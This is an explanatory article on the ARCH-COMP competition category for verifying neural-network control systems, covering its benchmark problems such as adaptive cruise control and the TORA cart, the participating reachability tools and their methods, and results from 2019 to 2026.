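# The ARCH-COMP competition for neural network control systems: its problems, tools and results, 2019 to 2026

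## What the competition asks the tools to prove

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for software that proves properties of dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to known equations. It runs alongside ARCH, the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden switches, as when a thermostat turns on a heater. The organisers founded the competition in 2017, as Abate, Althoff and colleagues recount in *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*. Since 2019 it has had a category called "Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems" (AINNCS) for physical systems that a neural network controls, such as a car that follows another car or a quadrotor that climbs to a set height. Tools in this category must prove that such a system behaves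 as required from every starting state in a given range.

Holzinger and Ladner (2026) list seven categories in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*. Three are defined by the form of the system's equations: piecewise constant, linear and nonlinear. The other four are AINNCS, stochastic models, falsification (the search for inputs that make a system break a requirement) and theorem proving. The 2026 competition is the tenth, counting from 2017. Holzinger and Ladner call it the thirteenth, which is the workshop's number.

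Goran Frehse of ENSTA Paris and Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich chair the competition. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University is evaluation chair and led the AINNCS category in 2025, according to that year's call for participation on ARCH-COMP's *Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems* page. Each category makes decisions by consensus as a group. Anyone in the group can propose a problem, and all should approve it. The participants then submit preliminary results, clear up misunderstandings about the problems, hand in their code and write a joint report. They know the problems in advance and can tune their tools to each one.

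The competition's declared aim is to show what current tools can do, without ranking them. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the latest AINNCS report, add that the choice of problems involved compromises and may favour some tools over others. According to their abstracts in EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), the 2026 reports on piecewise constant, linear and nonlinear systems do not rank the tools either. However, Abate and colleagues describe a closing session at the workshop in which the audience votes for a winning tool in each category.

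The tools' developers write the competition report. Of its thirteen authors in 2026, ten develop one of the four tools that took part (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach). Althoff both chairs the competition, with others, and develops CORA. The main safeguard is that entrants can inspect each other's solutions during the competition, and the organisers archive them publicly afterwards. Abate and colleagues know of no cheating so far, but they know of several cases in which an error in a model or a specification produced a lucky result.

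### The closed loop and its properties

Every AINNCS problem has two parts. The plant is the physical system, which differential or difference equations describe. The controller is a neural network that reads the plant's state and outputs a control input, such as a commanded acceleration. Together they form a closed loop, because the input changes the state and the new state changes the next input. For a plant in continuous time the equation is

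ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t)),

where x is the list of state variables (positions, speeds, angles), ẋ is its rate of change, u is the control input and f is a known function.

In most of the problems the controller acts only at regular moments. The time between two successive readings of the state is the control period, T. At each reading the network N computes an input, and that input stays constant until the next reading:

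u(t) = N(x(kT)) for kT ≤ t < (k+1)T, with k = 0, 1, 2, …

Engineers call this arrangement sample-and-hold. Late in each period, the plant is still running on an input computed from a slightly older state. One of the 2026 tools, immrax, cannot model this and instead analyses continuous feedback, an idealisation in which the input changes with the state at every instant. Strictly, that is a different system, and on some problems it gives a different answer.

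Each problem also fixes an initial set, which contains all the starting states that the proof must cover. This set is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. The property to prove is usually either safety, which requires the state to stay out of a forbidden region for the whole period under study, or reachability, which requires it to arrive in a target region by a deadline. The periods are short, from under a second to 40 seconds in the 2026 problems. All the tools in the first AINNCS competition worked with such a finite time limit (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019, *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*). Methods for unlimited time exist, such as finding a boundary that no trajectory can cross, but none of those tools used them.

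### Why good simulations prove nothing

A simulation computes the motion of a closed loop numerically from one starting state. One run that violates the property is enough to refute it, but no number of successful runs can prove it, because the initial set contains infinitely many states and a violation may start from one that no run has tried.

A second weakness of numerical simulation is that even a single run is inexact. The computer advances the motion in small steps and rounds its numbers, so the computed path is only close to the true one. A path that seems to graze a forbidden region may actually miss it. CORA's developers therefore use random simulations to look for violations, and recompute any violating run with guaranteed error bounds. JuliaReach's developers take the same precaution.

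The tools compute with sets to cover all the starting states at once. The reachable set at a given time is the set of all states the closed loop can be in at that time, starting from anywhere in the initial set. No program can compute it exactly for any but the simplest equations, so the tools compute an overapproximation, which is a set that certainly contains the reachable set and is usually larger. If the overapproximation stays clear of the forbidden region throughout, so does the reachable set, and the property holds. The method is therefore sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved.

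An overlap between the computed set and the forbidden region does not prove a violation. The system may really reach the states in the overlap, or the approximation may have added them. The overlap is not enough to determine which, so the verdict is "unknown". A verdict of "falsified" requires an actual run that violates the requirement, and "verified" requires a computed set that meets it everywhere. For a reachability property, the set must lie entirely inside the target, since a partial overlap shows only that the system may arrive there. A tool that runs out of time or memory also leaves the question open.

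*ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2021) gives results from two tools for the same cart, whose four state variables all had to stay between −2 and 2. NNV computed a set that stayed within these limits in three variables but exceeded them in the fourth, so the result was unknown. JuliaReach's developers split the initial set into 240 smaller boxes, which the tool analysed one by one, and it proved the property in 34 minutes. The states outside the limits in NNV's set were therefore states that the cart never reaches.

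ARCH-COMP has no program that rechecks a "verified" verdict. In some other verification competitions, a tool can supply a certificate with its answer for a separate program to check. Abate and colleagues explain that this is difficult for continuous systems because checking a certificate can be as hard as solving the original problem. The participants instead inspect plots of the computed sets, which can reveal gross errors but not subtle ones.

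### Why a closed loop is harder than a network alone

A separate competition, VNN-COMP, covers neural networks in isolation. Its tools analyze what outputs a network can produce for a given range of inputs. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every case as networks grow. But the analysis passes through the network only once, so it can overestimate the range of outputs only once.

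A tool analyzes a closed loop one control period at a time. From the set of possible states, it computes the set of inputs the network may give the plant, then the set of states the plant may reach under those inputs during the period. The next period starts from this resulting set, which includes states that cannot occur. The tool then also computes the network's inputs to the plant for those states, which enlarges the next set further.

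A small example shows how quickly a computed range can outgrow the true one. In a system whose state is a single number x, a controller adds u = −0.5x at each step, so the true state halves every time. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step and within 0.001 of zero after ten. But if a tool records only that x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, and not that u depends on x, it must allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, a pair that never occurs. Its range after one step is then −1.5 to 1.5. The range grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it extends more than 57 on either side of zero, even though the system is stable. Much of the tools' design goes into tracking how the input depends on the state, to exclude such impossible pairs.

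The number of control steps matters too. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail on the cart-pole problem because its control steps are so frequent. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times. In the 2021 competition, NNV ran out of memory on a model of a car because the sets it computed kept growing and the analysis needed too many steps and splits.

### The adaptive cruise control problem

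The cruise control problem has been in the category since 2019, and much of it can be checked by hand. A neural network controls a car, which the reports call the ego car, as it follows a lead car. The lead car suddenly brakes, and the tools must prove that the ego car keeps a safe distance for the next 5 seconds.

Both cars obey the same equations. For each car, with position x, speed v and acceleration a,

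ẋ = v, v̇ = a, ȧ = −2a + 2a_c − 0.0001v².

Here a_c is the commanded acceleration, and the last term represents air drag. Under the third equation, a car's acceleration takes about a second to close most of the gap to the commanded value. The lead car's command is −2 throughout, while the ego car's comes from the network, which has five layers of 20 neurons and a control period of 0.1 seconds. The network's five inputs are the driver's set speed (30), the desired time gap to the lead car (1.4 seconds), the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and the difference between their speeds.

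The initial set is as follows, with both accelerations at zero.

| | Position | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car | 90 to 110 | 32 to 32.2 |
| Ego car | 10 to 11 | 30 to 30.2 |

The ego car must always stay at least 10 + 1.4 · v_ego behind the lead car, which is 10 metres plus the distance the ego car covers in 1.4 seconds. This requirement is stricter than avoiding a collision, which is how the reports introduce the problem. An ego car 40 metres behind the lead car at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) would violate it without a collision.

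At the start the smallest possible distance is 90 − 11 = 79 metres, and the largest possible safe distance is 10 + 1.4 · 30.2 = 52.28 metres, so every starting state has at least 26 metres to spare. The lead car then slows by about 9 metres per second over the 5 seconds. If the ego car held a speed of 30.2 metres per second, the distance would shrink to about 67 metres in the worst case, still well above 52.28. To break the property, the network would have to command an acceleration of nearly 1 metre per second squared for the whole 5 seconds, behind a braking car. The proof therefore has to rule out only gross misbehaviour, and a tool can overestimate the set of reachable states considerably without reaching the limit.

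A tool still has to go through all 50 control periods. In the first, the network's inputs may be any distance from 79 to 100, any ego speed from 30 to 30.2 and any speed difference from 1.8 to 2.2. The tool computes the range of commands the network can give for these values, tracks the motion of both cars for 0.1 seconds and repeats the process from the resulting set. At each moment it can then compare the range of the actual distance with the range of the safe distance. If the two ranges never overlap, the property holds.

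The early results covered less than the full problem. In 2019 the developers of the tool Sherlock plotted their result only for lead-car positions from 90 to 91, a twentieth of the range, and proposed to treat the rest in similar slices. The tool Verisig could not handle the network's ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so its developers trained a different network. They verified it on 1/640 of the original box by volume and also expected verification to succeed on the remaining pieces. In 2021 JuliaReach verified the property in half a second, and NNV verified it as well, while Verisig again used a different network and a smaller set. Johnson and colleagues give the lead-car speed in that set as "from 32 to 30.05", presumably a typo for 32.05.

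In 2026, all four tools verified the property for the whole initial set, running on the same server. JuliaReach took 0.49 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. immrax was fastest at 0.12 seconds, but its proof assumes continuous feedback, so it does not cover the car whose controller acts ten times a second. None of the four proofs covers a lead car that brakes harder than the command of −2, or anything after the fifth second.

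## Eight editions, from five problems to twelve

The AINNCS category has run every year since 2019, and 2026 was its eighth edition. The organisers have used 14 problems, 12 of which are still in the set. Twelve tools have taken part, six of them only once. NNV entered seven times, JuliaReach six and CORA five, and no other tool has more than three entries.

| Year | Tools | Problems | Main change |
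|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | NNV, Sherlock, Verisig | 5 | First edition |
| 2020 | NNV, OVERT, ReachNN*, VenMAS | 7 | Two problems dropped, four added |
| 2021 | JuliaReach, NNV, Verisig | 7 | JuliaReach enters, Verisig returns |
| 2022 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV, POLAR | 10 | Three problems added |
| 2023 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV | 10 | All tools run on one server |
| 2024 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, GoTube, JuliaReach, NNV | 12 | Two problems added, three existing ones relaxed |
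| 2025 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach, NNV | 12 | immrax enters, with continuous feedback |
| 2026 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach | 12 | NNV absent for the first time |

The reports' numbering of the editions is sometimes inconsistent. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, call that year's edition the eighth in their abstract and, correctly, the sixth in their text.

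### The first five problems

In 2019, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues set four problems besides adaptive cruise control. In the cart-pole problem, a cart has to keep a pole upright by moving left and right. Its network has two outputs, and the larger one determines whether the cart gets a fixed-strength push to the left or the right.

The remaining three were named after Sherlock, one of the entrants. Sherlock-Benchmark-7 is a system of three short equations that doesn't model anything physical. The network must bring it to within 0.032 of zero in 2 seconds. Sherlock-Benchmark-9 is a cart on a spring, with a weight on a rotating arm inside it, and the network must steady the cart by turning the arm. It is usually called TORA, for "translational oscillations by a rotational actuator", and NNV and JuliaReach gave different verdicts on it in 2021. Sherlock-Benchmark-10, now called the unicycle,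 is a simple model of a car that must reach a small target area within 10 seconds, almost at rest and pointing in the right direction.

Sherlock did best in the first year. Its developers reported success on every problem except cart-pole, with running times ranging from under 4 seconds for part of the cruise control problem to 329 seconds for the unicycle. NNV produced reachable sets for cruise control and TORA, and Verisig had results for cruise control and cart-pole.

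Several of the gaps came mainly from limits on what the tools could represent, rather than from imprecision in the computed sets. The version of NNV that competed accepted only one control input, and the unicycle has two. NNV also could not represent the cart-pole controller, because the controller's output jumps between two values. Precision was the problem on Sherlock-Benchmark-7, where CORA, which NNV uses to analyse the plant, kept splitting the set of states to get a tighter result until it ran out of memory.

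The organisers reported that the three tools verified fewer than two of the five problems on average that year. The tools' individual results support this only on a strict count. Counting every reported result gives eight, or 2.7 per tool. An average below two allows at most five in total, and Sherlock alone has four. The organisers' figure therefore holds if one leaves out Verisig, which used a different network for cruise control, and credits NNV with one problem.

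### Growth from 2020 to 2023

The 2020 competition kept cruise control, TORA and the unicycle but dropped cart-pole and Sherlock-Benchmark-7 (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*, 2020). Only Verisig had reported results on cart-pole, and only Sherlock on Sherlock-Benchmark-7. Neither tool entered in 2020, which may be why those problems were dropped.

Four new problems replaced them:

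- VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It consists of nine small networks, and the previous advisory determines which one is in use.
- The single pendulum, a rod with a ball at its end that a motor has to bring close to upright.
- The double pendulum, which has two linked rods and two motors.
- The airplane, a simplified flight model with 12 state variables.

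Amir Maleki and Chelsea Sidrane, both then at Stanford University, wrote up the three pendulum and airplane problems. Sidrane also helped develop the tool OVERT. OVERT competed only in 2020, but all three problems are still in the set, as are two of the three named after Sherlock.

The 2020 edition also eased the TORA problem. In 2019, the problem statement gave a limit of −1 to 1 for only three of the cart's four variables. Since 2020, all four have had to stay between −2 and 2.

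The single pendulum was added in 2020 with a mistake in its problem statement. The controller acts every 0.05 seconds, and the rod must be within its limits from step 10 to step 20, or from 0.5 to 1 second. For tools that work in continuous time, however, the statement gives the interval as time 10 to time 20, apparently because the step numbers were mistaken for seconds. The 2022 statement has the correct times.

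The 2021 edition again had seven problems. NNV stayed from 2020, Verisig returned after missing that year, and JuliaReach took part for the first time. The other three tools from 2020 did not take part.

In 2022 the set grew to ten problems. In the first of the three new ones, attitude control, a network controls the rotation of a rigid body. In the second, a quadrotor must climb to a set height and stay there. In the third, a spacecraft approaches another and must keep its speed under a limit that depends on the distance between them. CORA and POLAR entered for the first time. POLAR builds on ideas from ReachNN* and shares some of its developers.

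Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2022), in *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*, report that the success rate rose from 60 percent in 2021 to 75 percent. This matches a count of 30 settled cases among the 40 pairs of a tool and a problem. CORA settled nine of the ten problems, JuliaReach and POLAR eight each, and NNV five, if its TORA result, which covers only one of the three controllers, is not counted.

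The count treats a falsified property as a success, which is reasonable because falsifying a property settles whether it holds. The comparison with 2021 is weaker because the tools were different. The two newcomers settled 17 of their 20 problems, while JuliaReach and NNV together settled 13 of 20, or 65 percent, so most of the rise came from the new tools.

In 2022, all four tools could handle every type of neuron in the benchmark set, which Verisig could not do in 2019. VerticalCAS was still awkward because it switches between networks and runs in discrete time. POLAR's developers skipped it, and the developers of CORA and JuliaReach wrote special code for it, as they still do.

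The 2023 edition is easier to compare with the 2022 one because it reused the ten problems and all three tools (CORA, JuliaReach and NNV) had competed the year before. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) shows that two of the three verified more instances than in 2022. All the tools ran on the same hardware for the first time.

### The relaxed problems of 2024

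In 2024 the organisers added two problems and changed the specifications of three others. Each change made the specification easier for the controller to meet than the 2022 version.

| Problem | Quantity | 2022 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | Starting angle | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.175 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Limits for all four variables | −1.0 to 1.7 | −1.7 to 2 |
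| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | Limits for all four variables | −0.5 to 1.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Airplane | Limits for sideways position | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1 to 1 |

In 2022, all four tools falsified all four of these properties. For the single pendulum, POLAR's developers reported a violation starting from angle 1.2 and angular speed 0.2. The new initial set excludes that corner.

The changes turned two of the four properties from false to true. In 2026 three tools verified the single pendulum, and two verified the double pendulum with the "less robust" controller. The other double pendulum controller and the airplane violate even the wider limits.

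This made the problems harder for the tools, because proving a property takes more work than finding one run that violates it. In 2022, CORA found a violation by the "less robust" controller in less than a second. Now that the property is true, CORA returns "unknown". JuliaReach took 11 seconds to falsify the old version and, on a different computer, about 14 minutes to verify the new one, after its developers had split the initial set into 72 boxes.

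The 2024 edition added two problems, a navigation task and a new cart-pole problem. In the navigation task, a robot has to reach a goal without touching an obstacle. The task comes with two networks, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained with a method, published earlier by CORA's developers, that is meant to make networks easier to verify.

The new cart-pole problem is very different from the 2019 one. The network's output now sets the cart's acceleration, whereas in 2019 the controller chose between two fixed pushes. The requirement is also far stricter. In 2019 the pole had to end up upright, and the explicit limits, which applied for at least 12 seconds, were 15 degrees for its angle and 2.4 for the cart's position. In the current version, the angle, its rate of change and the cart's position must all stay within 0.001 of zero from 8 to 10 seconds. For the angle, that is 0.001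 radians, or about 0.06 degrees.

The 2024 edition had five tools, the most so far, as CROWN-Reach and GoTube joined three earlier entrants. CROWN-Reach extends a well-known verifier for networks in isolation to closed loops. GoTube encloses the possible runs only up to a chosen level of statistical confidence, so its "verified" results, unlike those of the other tools, are not proofs. GoTube did not return in 2025.

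### The same twelve since then

The problems have not changed since 2024. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives results comparable to those of the year before, on the same problems and hardware. The only new tool was immrax, whose verdicts on the single pendulum and attitude control differed from those of the other tools because it assumes continuous feedback.

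Sasaki and colleagues say the set was kept again in 2026 because several problems remain open and a stable set lets the community follow progress from year to year. They found the verdicts of the four tools essentially unchanged from 2025, and the most notable change was that JuliaReach had become faster. NNV had entered all seven earlier editions but did not take part in 2026, although researchers at Vanderbilt University, where it was developed, still led the report.

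A stable set of problems is useful for comparison, but it is now a weak test of the strongest tools. The authors suggest that harder problems, with larger networks, more complex plants or more demanding requirements, would help drive further development.

Some earlier plans have also not been carried out. In 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues intended to add hybrid plants and to state the requirements in a standard format that programs can read. None of the current plants is hybrid, and in 2026 the requirements were still in a plain text file. A standard format would make errors like the one in the pendulum's time limits less likely, since every tool would read the same file.

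The organisers have not made the existing controllers larger either. They had cruise control networks with 3, 5, 7 and 10 hidden layers from the start, but the competition has used only the one with five.

### Twenty-three instances, twenty-one decided

The twelve problems contain 23 instances. The competition uses this term for each combination of controller, property and setting, and gives a separate verdict for each. VerticalCAS has eight instances, which combine four initial climb rates with two rules for choosing the pilot's acceleration. TORA has three, the double pendulum and the navigation task have two each, and the other eight problems have one each.

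The table lists the problems in the order they entered the competition. "5 × 20" means five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The number of control periods is the length of time under study divided by the control period. The sizes of the pendulum and airplane networks come from the 2022 report. The cart-pole problem statement does not include a network size.

| Problem | Since | State variables | Controller | Control periods | Property | Outcome in 2026 |
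|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2019 | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | Safety | Verified |
| TORA | 2019 | 4 | 3 × 100; two of 3 × 20 | 20; 10 | Safety; reachability | 3 verified |
| Unicycle | 2019 | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | Reachability | Verified |
| VerticalCAS | 2020 | 3, plus the last advisory | Nine of 5 × 20 | 10 | Safety | 3 verified, 5 falsified |
| Single pendulum | 2020 | 2 | 2 × 25 | 20 | Reach a range and stay | Verified |
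| Double pendulum | 2020 | 4 | Two of 2 × 25 | 20 | Safety | 1 verified, 1 falsified |
| Airplane | 2020 | 12 | 100, 100, 20 | 20 | Safety | Falsified |
| Attitude control | 2022 | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | Safety | Verified |
| Quadrotor | 2022 | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | Reach a range and stay | Verified |
| Spacecraft docking | 2022 | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | Safety | Unknown |
| Navigation | 2024 | 4 | Two of 2 × 64 | 30 | Reachability and safety | 2 verified |
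| Cart-pole | 2024 | 4 | Not given | 500 | Reach a range and stay | Unknown for the full initial set |

The outcomes combine the results of CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, the three tools that model sample-and-hold control. An instance counts as decided if at least one of them verified or falsified it. Together the tools decided 21 of the 23 instances, verifying 14 and falsifying 7. Spacecraft docking and cart-pole are still undecided. CORA's results table lists cart-pole as verified, but with an asterisk, because the proof covers an initial set with only 40 percent of the original width in each variable.

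CROWN-Reach decided all 21 instances by itself. CORA decided all but the double pendulum with the "less robust" controller. JuliaReach decided 15. Its developers analysed VerticalCAS under only one of the two rules for the pilot, and the tool was not precise enough for the quadrotor or for the navigation network with ordinary training.

The three tools never contradict each other, and at least two of them agree on each of the 21 instances. This agreement is useful evidence that the verdicts are correct, since nobody rechecks a "verified" verdict with a separate program and three teams are unlikely to make the same programming error. It would not reveal a mistake in the problem statement, which all three tools would share.

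immrax reported on six instances. It verified four of them, and its results table marks the single pendulum and attitude control as falsified. Because of its continuous feedback, these verdicts neither confirm nor refute the others.

VerticalCAS counts heavily in the figure of 21 out of 23 because it supplies eight of the instances. Each of the eight takes less than half a second. They are also simplified, since the full requirement covers every acceleration the pilot may choose, while each instance fixes the choice by a rule. Without VerticalCAS, the tools decided 13 of 15 instances, verifying 11 and falsifying 2.

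## How the tools work, shown on the TORA cart

TORA has only four state variables and almost linear equations, but it comes with three networks and two kinds of property. All six tools that have entered the competition since 2024 have reported results on it, which makes it useful for comparing their methods.

### The cart and its controllers

TORA's cart rolls without friction, and a spring connects it to a wall. The state consists of the cart's position x₁ and speed x₂, and the angle x₃ and angular speed x₄ of the weighted arm inside it:

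ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin(x₃), ẋ₃ = x₄, ẋ₄ = u.

The network sets u, the arm's angular acceleration. This acceleration affects the cart only through the term 0.1 sin(x₃), which never exceeds 0.1. With the arm at rest at angle zero, the cart would move back and forth forever, once every 6.3 seconds.

The largest of the three networks, the ReLU controller, has three hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons each. The other two have three hidden layers of 20 neurons each. In the results, they are called the sigmoid controller and the ReLU/tanh controller, after the functions their neurons compute. Sigmoid and tanh are smooth S-shaped curves. Sigmoid runs from 0 to 1, and tanh runs from −1 to 1.

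| | ReLU controller | Sigmoid and ReLU/tanh controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Control period | 1 second | 0.5 seconds |
| Time under study | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Starting position x₁ | 0.6 to 0.7 | −0.77 to −0.75 |
| Starting speed x₂ | −0.7 to −0.6 | −0.45 to −0.43 |
| Starting angle x₃ | −0.4 to −0.3 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Starting angular speed x₄ | 0.5 to 0.6 | −0.3 to −0.28 |
| Property | All four variables stay between −2 and 2 | x₁ reaches −0.1 to 0.2 while x₂ is in −0.9 to −0.6 |

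The problem statement describes both small networks as having sigmoid hidden layers and a tanh output. This is probably a mistake, because the developers of four tools distinguish a sigmoid network from one that ends in tanh. In 2024, CROWN-Reach's developers also pointed out in the report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues that the printed output scaling does not fit the sigmoid network.

Part of the ReLU controller's property follows from the equations alone. The quantity √(x₁² + x₂²), which measures how far the cart is from rest, starts at 0.99 or less and cannot grow by more than 0.1 per second. The cart's position and speed therefore stay within their limits for the first 10 seconds, whatever the network does. The arm's angular speed has no such bound, since a constant u of 1 would push it from 0.6 past the limit of 2 after 1.4 seconds. A proof has to show that the network keeps braking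 the arm correctly.

### One control period at a time

In every control period, the sound tools for sample-and-hold control all repeat the two steps already described, first computing the network's outputs and then the plant's motion. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call the result of the plant step a flowpipe in *POLAR-Express*. A flowpipe is a chain of sets that covers every moment of the period, not only its end, and the tool compares all of it with the limits. With the ReLU controller, the tools go through the two steps 20 times.

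For the plant step, *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind CORA's method, adds the input to the state as an extra variable whose rate of change is zero. TORA becomes a system of five variables with no controller, and any method for ordinary differential equations can handle it until the next reading.

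### Two periods with plain intervals

The earlier example of a state that halves at every step had only one variable. TORA's arm has two, and it shows both how plain ranges lose the link between state and input and how a tool can keep it. If u stays constant for one second, the arm's motion has an exact solution:

new x₃ = x₃ + x₄ + u/2, new x₄ = x₄ + u.

Suppose the rule u = −0.5x₃ − x₄ replaces the ReLU network. With the starting ranges from the table, −0.5x₃ lies between 0.15 and 0.2 and −x₄ between −0.6 and −0.5, so u lies between −0.45 and −0.3. The smallest possible new angle then appears to be −0.4 + 0.5 − 0.225 = −0.125. But this sum combines the state (−0.4, 0.5) with u = −0.45, which never occurs together because the rule gives u = −0.3 for that state.

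| | Start | After 1 second | After 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle, true range | −0.4 to −0.3 | −0.05 to 0.075 | 0.063 to 0.131 |
| Angle, plain intervals | −0.4 to −0.3 | −0.125 to 0.15 | −0.263 to 0.456 |
| Angular speed, true range | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.15 to 0.2 | −0.038 to 0.025 |
| Angular speed, plain intervals | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.05 to 0.3 | −0.325 to 0.313 |

After two periods, the interval ranges are about ten times as wide as the true ones. After four, the computed range for the angle is 4.8 wide, which is wider than the permitted range of −2 to 2, and 16 periods remain. Wang and colleagues report that early attempts to combine interval bounds for the network with standard analysis of the plant failed in this way.

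The remedy is to write every quantity in terms of the same unknowns. Let α and β be two numbers between −1 and 1, and write the starting state as

x₃ = −0.35 + 0.05α, x₄ = 0.55 + 0.05β.

The rule then gives u = −0.375 − 0.025α − 0.05β, and the state after one second is

new x₃ = 0.0125 + 0.0375α + 0.025β, new x₄ = 0.175 − 0.025α.

β cancels out in the angular speed. Letting α and β run from −1 to 1 gives the exact ranges, both here and after the second period. A zonotope is a set written in this form, as a centre plus fixed directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1.

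A real network is not linear, so a tool has to approximate it and allow for the error. In the example, u might become −0.375 − 0.025α − 0.05β + 0.01γ, where γ is a new factor for the error, also between −1 and 1. Each control period adds new errors. If the controller damps the motion, it also damps the older errors, and the computed set can stay small for the whole time under study.

The plant step can also lose precision. The state of a free cart moves in a circle in the plane of position and speed, so a square of starting states turns as it moves, and an upright box has to be larger than the tilted square to contain it. A tool that put a new upright box around the set after every tiny time step would enlarge it by a factor of about e^t after t seconds, which is about 150 after 5 seconds and nearly 500 million after 20. Specialists call this the wrapping effect. Tools limit it by keeping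 the set in symbolic form and computing a box only when they need one.

### How the tools enclose a single neuron

All the sound tools replace each neuron with a simpler enclosure, which is guaranteed to contain its output. A ReLU neuron whose input range does not include zero needs no approximation, because over that whole range it either outputs zero or passes its input on. Otherwise the methods differ, and the table shows their enclosures for an input z between −1 and 1.

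| Enclosure of the neuron's output | Used by |
|---|---|
| 0.5z + 0.25, plus or minus 0.25 | JuliaReach |
| 0.25z² + 0.5z + 0.25, minus at most 0.25 | CORA |
| At least 0, at least z, at most 0.5z + 0.5 | NNV |
| At least cz, for a chosen c between 0 and 1, and at most 0.5z + 0.5 | CROWN-Reach |

CORA's curved band is half as thick as JuliaReach's straight one. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, the formula for the curved band is accurate when the input range is roughly symmetric around zero and loses accuracy when one side is much longer. For sigmoid and tanh neurons, they fit the curve to ten sample points, measure the error on a fine grid, and add a margin because the error may be larger between grid points.

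### CORA, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach

CORA represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, which extend the α and β notation above by allowing products and powers of the factors, such as α² or α³β, so a set can have curved edges. Dependent factors, like α and β, can appear in several terms and record how the quantities are related. Independent factors each appear in only one term and account for errors.

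To pass a set through a layer, CORA computes each neuron's weighted input and bounds its range. It then chooses a quadratic approximation of the activation function, applies it to the whole set and adds the approximation error as a new independent factor. Squaring multiplies the number of terms, so four terms can become 14 after one layer, 119 after two and 7,259 after three if nothing shortens the expression. CORA therefore merges terms with the same powers and, in deep networks, replaces the least important ones with a slightly larger enclosure. The resulting control input has the same dependent factors as the state, so CORA can combine the two while keeping track of how the input depends on the state.

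Wang and colleagues nevertheless put CORA among the tools that track only the range of the reachable set. Their own tool uses a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remaining error. The polynomial's variables are the starting state and the time, so the model also shows which starting states lead where. Polynomial zonotopes lack this property because their factors need not correspond to the starting state. This link between starting and later states is different from the link between state and input within each period, which CORA keeps and the plain intervals lost.

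JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it converts between the two in every control period. Kochdumper and colleagues consider this its weak point because the conversion loses dependencies. Christian Schilling, a co-author of their paper, also develops JuliaReach, which gives the criticism some weight. For TORA, JuliaReach's developers use polynomials of third order in time but only first order in the state. These are quick to compute and describe small sets well, but large sets less accurately.

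CROWN-Reach extends the verifier α,β-CROWN, which handles the network. α,β-CROWN works backwards from the network's output to its input and produces two linear functions of the state, one never above the network's output and one never below it. For the rule in the example, they might be −0.5x₃ − x₄ − 0.01 and −0.5x₃ − x₄ + 0.01. The program can adjust the slope c of the lower bounds to make the enclosure tighter. CROWN-Reach analyses the plant with Flow*, a library for Taylor models, and inserts the plant's Taylor models into the two linear functions, which preserves the control input's dependence on the state. Its developers say that the network part can handle very large networks, but the competition hardly tests this because no controller in it has more than a thousand neurons.

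### NNV and immrax

NNV's star sets also consist of a centre and directions multiplied by factors, but the factors have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities. This lets NNV cut a set in two wherever a ReLU neuron's input changes sign and follow both parts exactly. With the 300 hidden neurons of TORA's ReLU controller, this could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ sets. NNV can instead use the triangle in the table, which keeps a single set and adds one factor and three inequalities per neuron.

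NNV relies on CORA to analyze nonlinear plants such as TORA. Wang and colleagues classify NNV as a tool that passes on only ranges. Early methods based on exact sets also had to merge their many pieces again, often into plain boxes, and Kochdumper and colleagues say this often caused large overapproximations.

*immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) is a toolbox that does not loop over control periods. It turns a system of n variables into an embedding system of 2n variables, a lower and an upper limit for each original variable. The rules for these limits ensure that one run of the embedding system encloses all runs of the original, so immrax needs only one simulation and is very fast. In TORA, for instance, the lower limit of the position changes at a rate equal to the lower limit of the speed. The lower limit of the speed changes at a rate that depends on the upper limit of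 the position, where the spring pulls hardest.

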